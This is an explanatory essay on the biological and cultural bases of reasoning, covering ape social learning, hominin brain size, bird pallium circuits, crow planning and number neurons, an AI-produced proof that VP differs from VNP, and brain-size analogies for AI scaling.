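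In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave 66 chimpanzees a puzzle box that none of them solved in three months. After the team trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned the solution. Chimpanzees can therefore learn a skill from others that they don't invent themselves, which is one requirement for cumulative culture.

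Apes seem less ready than children to replace a method that still works. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, only a small minority switched to a more efficient method they had watched, until their old method became much less efficient. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (Davis, Rawlings and colleagues, 2022), most children switched, although many later went back to the old method.

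### What culture requires of a brain

Culture alone does not explain human abilities, because apes raised in human homes do not acquire most of them. Some have learned signs, but not much grammar, and none has learned algebra. There must also be some biological difference that lets humans absorb and pass on so much culture.

Tomasello attributes people's ability to learn from one another to a set of evolved social skills. Cantlon and Piantadosi would point to greater information capacity, which would let a child follow longer sentences and procedures. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) describes a third possibility, that human infants learn from other people because they can't move around. Under this hypothesis, young chimpanzees explore alone while human babies spend months watching their caregivers, and the habit lasts into later life.

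Human abilities need both a suitable brain and a culture, so no fixed share of the advantage belongs to either. In a made-up example, ability equals brain capacity times shared knowledge. An ape has 1 unit of each, and a modern human has 3 units of capacity and 10 of knowledge, so ability rises from 1 to 30. Culture accounts for 27 of the 29 added points, or 93 percent, if the brain changes first, but only 9 points, or 31 percent, if culture changes first. Any claim that culture explains a particular percentage of the gap has the same problem.

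### Could gradual brain growth produce a sudden change?

A steady rise in the number of neurons could have a sudden effect if an ability needs a minimum capacity, as in Cantlon and Piantadosi's example of the ABAB pattern. For language, the minimum might be enough memory to connect the start of a sentence with its end.

Cultural knowledge could also have a threshold, accumulating only if each generation preserves enough of it. If each generation preserves 94 percent of what the previous one knew and adds new knowledge equal to 5 percent of what it preserved, the total shrinks by about 1.3 percent per generation (0.94 × 1.05 = 0.987). If each preserves 96 percent, the total grows by 0.8 percent per generation and is almost 2,900 times as large after 1,000 generations. A small improvement in memory, language or teaching could therefore turn a culture that loses knowledge into one that accumulates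 it.

In this example the brain never makes a sudden leap, so a burst of new tools in the archaeological record wouldn't prove that one occurred. In another paper that Segev summarises, the linguist Cedric Boeckx also rejects the idea of a sudden "cognitive modernity".

Better evidence would come from species with neuron counts between those of great apes and humans. If the effect of neuron count is gradual, these species should have partial grammar or slowly accumulating technology, but if there is a threshold, those below it should resemble apes. No living land mammal appears to fall in this range. Dolphins might, but they are hard to test.

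Training experiments could also help distinguish a gradual limit from a strict threshold. If the limit is gradual, apes should make more errors as sequences get longer, but improve with practice. If there is a strict threshold, they should learn sequences up to a certain length and perform at chance on longer ones, however long they train.

### Small-brained hominins

Fossils show that two hominins, species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees, had small brains surprisingly late. *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until at least 60,000 years ago and had a brain of about 430 millilitres. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa roughly 335,000 to 236,000 years ago and had a brain of about 465 to 610 millilitres, compared with nearly 1,500 in modern humans. If the cortex of these two species resembled that of living great apes, they had perhaps 6 to 9 billion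 cortical neurons.

Archaeologists have found stone tools in the same cave as the bones of *Homo floresiensis*. If this small-brained species made them, making simple stone tools does not require a large brain. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* reports that four chimpanzees did not learn the skill from demonstrations. Different brain wiring, more suitable hands or a longer tradition of toolmaking could explain the contrast. *Homo floresiensis* may also have descended from a larger-brained species and kept some of that species' brain organisation as its own brain shrank.

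*Homo naledi* could provide a stronger test. Lee Berger and colleagues argued in 2023 that the species buried its dead and engraved cave walls. If they are right, some symbolic behaviour is possible with a brain far smaller than ours. But reviewers judged the original evidence inadequate, the burial claim remains disputed, and nobody has established who made the engravings or when.

We can't tell from either species whether a small brain is enough for language, because speech leaves no fossils and brain volume gives only a rough idea of neuron number. The case of Daniel Lyons, whose 680-gram brain was only slightly heavier than the largest known for *Homo naledi*, suggests that a small volume alone may not rule out language. A lack of complex tools wouldn't settle the question either, since *Homo sapiens* had modern-sized brains for almost 300,000 years before anyone invented writing.

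## Can birds and machines reason without a neocortex?

Crows can choose a tool for a task they will face ten minutes later, and AI systems have proved a theorem that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1979. Neither has a neocortex, so these kinds of reasoning don't require six layers or cortical columns. The bird evidence is complicated, though, because parts of the bird brain have wiring that resembles layers and columns, and the abilities of crows may be closer to those of monkeys than to those of apes.

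### The bird pallium

Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago. Both have a pallium, but the mammalian pallium is mostly a layered sheet, while the bird pallium is mostly dense clusters of neurons. Many of these clusters belong to the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), a large mass of tissue deep in the forebrain.

In the early twentieth century, anatomists took the missing layers as a sign that birds acted mostly on reflex. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) recounts how this view changed. In the 1960s, the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten traced circuits in the DVR of pigeons, found that they resembled those of the neocortex, and concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. Decades later, the anatomist Luis Puelles compared embryos and found that the DVR and the neocortex grow from different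 parts of the pallium. He concluded that the two had evolved separately.

Martin Stacho and colleagues found a closer resemblance in 2020. They passed polarised light through thin slices of pigeon and barn owl brains to see the direction of nerve fibres, and used tracers to follow the connections. In the sensory parts of the pallium, some fibres ran across the clusters and linked them into repeating, column-like circuits that sat side by side. Others ran along the clusters, as connections within a cortical layer do, and led to areas for association and movement.

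A bird can therefore have something like layers and columns without a neocortex. But the evidence comes from sensory areas, as *NSF Workshop Report* (2025) also notes in its summary of this work. It doesn't show that the areas crows use for abstract tasks are arranged the same way.

### Similar circuits from different parts of the embryo

In February 2025, *Science* published three studies on the dispute between Karten and Puelles. One of them, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo et al., 2025), compared the development of chicks, mice and geckos. In both chicks and mice, sensory signals pass through three groups of neurons.

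| Role in the circuit | Mouse cortex | Chick DVR |
|---|---|---|
| Receives signals from the thalamus | Layer 4 | Entopallium |
| Combines signals | Layers 2 and 3 | Dorsal nidopallium |
| Sends signals out of the pallium | Layers 5 and 6 | Arcopallium |

Researchers injected embryos with a chemical that dividing cells absorb. Cells that stop dividing soon afterwards keep it, which shows where neurons born that day end up. In chicks, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus are among the first to form. In mice, other cortical neurons form before those of layer 4, which also receive signals from the thalamus. The last neurons to form settle in layers 2 and 3 in mice, but stay outside the sensory circuit in this part of the chick's DVR.

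Birds also don't build the circuit out of radial units. A single stem cell in a mammal can produce every type of excitatory neuron in the cortical circuit, whereas a chick needs at least two stem cells in different places. Chicks and mice had similar patterns of gene activity in their inhibitory neurons, but not in most of their excitatory neurons.

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits probably evolved separately and became alike because they do similar work. They acknowledge that their methods can't rule out a shared origin, since development could have changed while the finished circuit stayed the same. They also assume that inherited circuits should develop in similar ways, which not all biologists accept.

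The second study, from Heidelberg University's *Complex Evolution* (2025), mapped cell types across the bird pallium and found that some had hardly changed over hundreds of millions of years while others had changed a lot. The third found that chickens, mice and humans share some of the DNA that controls the development of these regions. Experts disagreed about how to interpret the results. Maria Tosches, a neurobiologist at Columbia University, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, while Onur Güntürkün, who studies bird brains in Bochum, thought the findings fitted Karten's ideas better.

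Either answer would mean that a six-layered sheet is only one way to house this circuit. Separate evolution would also suggest that the three-part circuit is a particularly useful design, because it would have evolved more than once. It may not be the only useful one, since octopuses solve puzzles and unscrew jar lids with brains that have no pallium.

### How many neurons do crows and parrots have?

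A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams, less than a third as much as a capuchin's, yet the two animals have similar numbers of neurons in the pallium. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz et al., 2016) reports that parrots and songbirds, which include crows, have twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. The table compares two birds from that study with primates from earlier counts.

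| Animal | Brain mass (grams) | Neurons in pallium or cortex (billions) | Millions of these neurons per gram of brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven | 14 | 1.2 | 86 |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 | 1.9 | 90 |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 | 1.1 | 21 |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 | 1.7 | 18 |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 6–7 | 13–16 |

The last column shows more than a twofold difference partly because birds have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium than mammals do. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* (2018) used Olkowicz's data to compare neuron counts in the pallium and cerebellum. For every neuron in the cerebellum, parrots have 1.6 in the pallium, songbirds about 1 and mammals 0.26.

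Where neurons are in the pallium may matter as well. *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance* (Ströckens et al., 2022) compared crows and their relatives with chickens, pigeons and ostriches. Ostriches had about as many neurons in the whole pallium as the crow family, but the crow family had about twice as many in the association areas. This resembles the pattern in humans, whose additional cortex lies mostly in association areas.

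### A planning test for crows

In a typical planning test, an animal must choose a tool it can use later from among useless objects. It could pass by picking the object that had brought it the most food, without considering the future. Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020), in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, designed a stricter test in which every tool had been useful before.

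They first taught crows to use three tools. A stick moved meat out of a tube, a stone released food from a box with a collapsing platform, and a hook worked a food dispenser. The crows then learned a sequence of events, with only the tube:

1. A crow saw the baited tube for one minute and then moved to the next compartment, where it couldn't see the tube.
2. Five minutes later it could take one of five objects: the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball or a small piece of food.
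3. Ten minutes after that, a door opened and the crow could take its choice to the tube.

In some trials the tube held only apple and the crow could have meat straight away, so the best choice was to ignore the tools and take the meat.

In the test, the team replaced the tube with the platform box or the dispenser, in alternating trials. The crows had never encountered these devices in this sequence. If they preferred the object that had recently gotten them the most food, they would choose the stick and fail every time.

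Nine crows began the training and four completed it. In ten test trials, one of the four chose the right tool nine times, two chose it seven times, and one chose it three times. A crow that picked at random from the five objects would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting seven or more right. Even if the crows had learned to ignore the ball and the food and guessed among the three tools, the chance would be about 2 percent.

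The three successful crows must have remembered which device they had seen, but it is less certain that they imagined using it. Each had already learned that the platform box goes with the stone, so remembering the box might have made the stone attractive. Boeckle and colleagues think this unlikely but can't exclude it. They suggest a test in which the crow watches someone remove or destroy the device. A crow that plans should then take the apple instead of the stone.

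Similar doubts apply to experiments in which ravens saved tools and tokens for later use. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (2020) cites this behavior as apparent planning but notes that other researchers interpret it differently.

### Neurons for a planned number

Andreas Nieder's laboratory in Tübingen has recorded from single neurons in crows while they work on abstract tasks. For *Number selective sensorimotor neurons in the crow translate perceived numerosity* (2022), Kirschhock and Nieder trained two carrion crows to peck a screen the number of times shown in an image, either as one to five dots or as a numeral from 1 to 5. After a pause of about a second, the crow pecked, and then pecked a separate symbol to show that it had finished.

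The experimenters varied the size and position of the dots, the typeface of the numerals and the timing of the pecks, so that the crows couldn't rely on them. The crows pecked the right number of times in 75 and 72 percent of trials. Guessing would have been right in 14 to 33 percent, depending on the number.

Kirschhock and Nieder recorded 339 neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), an association area at the back of the DVR. During the pause, 80 of them responded selectively to the number of pecks the crow was about to make. A neuron tuned to three, for example, fired most before three pecks and less before two or four, whether the crow had seen three dots or the numeral 3.

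The team then trained a computer program to work out the planned number from the neurons' activity in trials with dots. When tested on trials with numerals, it was right 49 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance. It could also predict, before the first peck, whether a crow that was about to make a mistake would peck too few or too many times. This links the neurons' activity closely to the crows' behaviour, although the team didn't alter the activity to see whether the behaviour changed.

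The result shows that a brain without a neocortex can represent a number independently of the image that conveys it. This ability falls far short of arithmetic. The crows made more errors with larger numbers, as animals do when they estimate quantities rather than count exactly, and they learned the task over many sessions of several hundred trials each.

Many researchers regard the NCL as the bird's counterpart to the prefrontal cortex. *Input and Output Connections of the Crow Nidopallium Caudolaterale* (2024) confirms that it receives input from several senses, though it develops from a different part of the embryo than the prefrontal cortex does. *A neuronal correlate for time interval estimation in the crow's telencephalon* (Johnston, Kirschhock and Nieder, 2025) reports NCL neurons tuned to waits of 1.5, 3 or 6 seconds. *Cell-type specific pallial circuits shape categorical tuning responses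 in the crow telencephalon* (Ditz, Fechner and Nieder, 2022) reports that neighbouring excitatory cells tend to prefer the same number, while inhibitory cells mostly show the opposite pattern.

### Are crows as clever as apes?

Güntürkün says that a bird with a 10-gram brain does "pretty much the same" as a chimpanzee. If he is right, neuron number is a doubtful explanation of cognitive ability, because a chimpanzee has at least five times as many cortical neurons as a raven has in its pallium. If crows instead perform more like monkeys, their abilities are about what their neuron count would predict.

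The best evidence for the stronger claim is *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020), which adapted tests that Herrmann and colleagues had given to children and apes. Young ravens scored about as well as adult chimpanzees and orangutans on many of the tasks. However, baboons and macaques also score about as well as great apes on these tests, so the scores can't show whether ravens more closely resemble chimpanzees or macaques.

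*Working memory capacity of crows and monkeys arises from similar neuronal computations* (2021) concludes that crows and monkeys evolved different brains with similar performance, and perhaps similar limits. This fits Cantlon and Piantadosi's view that capacity matters more than special adaptations, though the study tested only two crows.

*Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* (2017) raises another problem. Much of the crow family's reputation comes from different species doing what they are adapted to do, such as New Caledonian crows using tools and scrub-jays hiding food. No species has shown the whole set of skills. Boeckle and colleagues partly answer this objection because their New Caledonian crows used stones as tools, which nobody has seen the species do in the wild, but wild New Caledonian crows do make and use other tools.

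Neuron density alone probably doesn't make birds clever. Caspar and colleagues point out that some fishes also have densely packed neurons, and bird species with higher densities had fewer reported innovations. Density is more likely to matter because it lets a light brain hold many neurons, which is useful to an animal that flies.

### A theorem proved by AI

Machines are a more extreme test because they have no neurons. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs, produced by their AI systems, that two classes of mathematical problem called VP and VNP are different. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured this in 1979. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calls it the year's most important result in his field so far.

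The proofs concern two calculations on a matrix, a square table of numbers. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, each term is still a product of one number from each row and column. The determinant adds some of these terms and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all.

A matrix with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10^18 such terms. Students learn a shortcut for the determinant that subtracts multiples of one row from another and takes only some thousands of steps. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that no method using only addition and multiplication can compute it for a matrix with n rows in a number of steps that stays below some fixed power of n.

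Anthropic's proof shows that any such method needs at least 2^(c × (log n)^(4/3)) steps, where c is a constant. For large enough matrices, this exceeds any fixed power n^k, because n^k equals 2^(k × log n) and (log n)^(4/3) grows faster than log n. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known method takes roughly 2^n steps, far more than either bound, so nobody yet knows how hard the permanent is.

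Both companies also supplied versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, so the result doesn't depend on trusting the AI. The proof from Anthropic's system uses almost none of the best-known approach, a long programme that mathematicians had developed based on algebraic geometry. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) notes that the result leaves the more famous question of P versus NP open.

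### What the machines do and don't tell us about the cortex

The systems that produced these proofs are large artificial neural networks. Each unit adds up numbers from other units, weighted by connection strength, and passes on a result. The networks' layers are successive stages of calculation, with no counterpart to the thalamic input of layer 4 or to the signals that layers 5 and 6 send out of the cortex. They also have no modules modelled on cortical columns, unlike Monty, the software based on the Thousand Brains theory.

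Proving VP ≠ VNP is abstract reasoning by any ordinary standard, so abstract reasoning of this kind doesn't require cortical anatomy. Layers and columns might still help humans by saving enough wiring and energy to make reasoning possible inside a skull. A brain that uses 516 kilocalories a day runs on about 25 watts, while a single chip for training AI can draw 700 watts.

The proofs also don't show that mathematicians' brains work in the same way, since different steps can give the same answer. For example, the determinant can be computed either by adding up every term or by subtracting rows.

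These systems, however, show only that a machine can reason after learning from human writing, not that such reasoning would have appeared without brains like ours. They are more like a child at school than a species that evolved alone, and they add to the evidence that accumulated culture accounts for much of what humans can do.

A correct proof doesn't show whether the AI system that wrote it is conscious. There is slightly more evidence for crows. In a 2020 study, Nieder and colleagues trained crows to report whether they had seen a very faint shape, and found neurons in the NCL whose later activity followed the crow's report rather than the brightness of the shape. They took this as a sign of conscious perception. An AI system's statement that it sees something is weaker evidence, because the system has learned from many sentences in which people say they see things.

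### Brain size as an argument about AI

Some AI researchers have also argued from brains to machines. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a talk at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. He predicted that the usual way of improving language models, training larger ones on more text, would end because the supply of text was limited. He then showed a graph of brain mass against body mass. Both axes were logarithmic, so a scaling rule appears as a straight line whose slope is the exponent. Most mammals lay along one line, but humans and their extinct relatives lay along a steeper one.

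Sutskever used the graph as a precedent. He argued that because evolution had produced a different way to scale, AI researchers might find something new to scale too. This modest argument doesn't depend on the claim that bigger brains are always cleverer.

But the steeper line is a weak precedent. In Miller and colleagues' data, the brain grew by half between *Homo erectus* and modern humans without any increase in average female body mass. No exponent relating brain size to body size can describe that growth. The steep line mostly reflects brain growth over time that had causes other than body size, and it doesn't identify those causes. An AI system has no body mass, so the graph can't show its designers what to increase.

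Even setting the body aside, whether an artificial network is larger than the human cortex can depend on whether one compares its parameters with neurons or synapses. A parameter is a number that sets the strength of one connection in the network, so it is more like a synapse than a neuron. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, 11 times the number of neurons in the human cortex. But if each cortical neuron has 20,000 synapses, the cortex has 320 trillion of them, about 1,800 for every parameter in GPT-3. A real neuron may also do more than an artificial unit, since its branches can process inputs separately.

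Brains and artificial neural networks also acquire their abilities differently. Training adjusts every parameter directly to reduce the model's errors. Evolution changes genes, which affect the brain only through development, and it favours whatever helps an animal survive and reproduce. Each person then learns from limited experience. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard 73 million by the age of ten, while GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, most of which are words or parts of words.

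Artificial networks can test one part of the scale argument, because their designers can change the size and keep everything else the same. OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3 with the same basic design and amount of text. The version with 13 billion parameters solved two-digit addition and subtraction problems only about half the time, while the 175-billion version almost always solved them. Greater size alone can therefore make an unreliable ability reliable, as the neuron-number explanation requires. However, the increase in parameters was 13-fold, and humans have only about 2.5 times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees.
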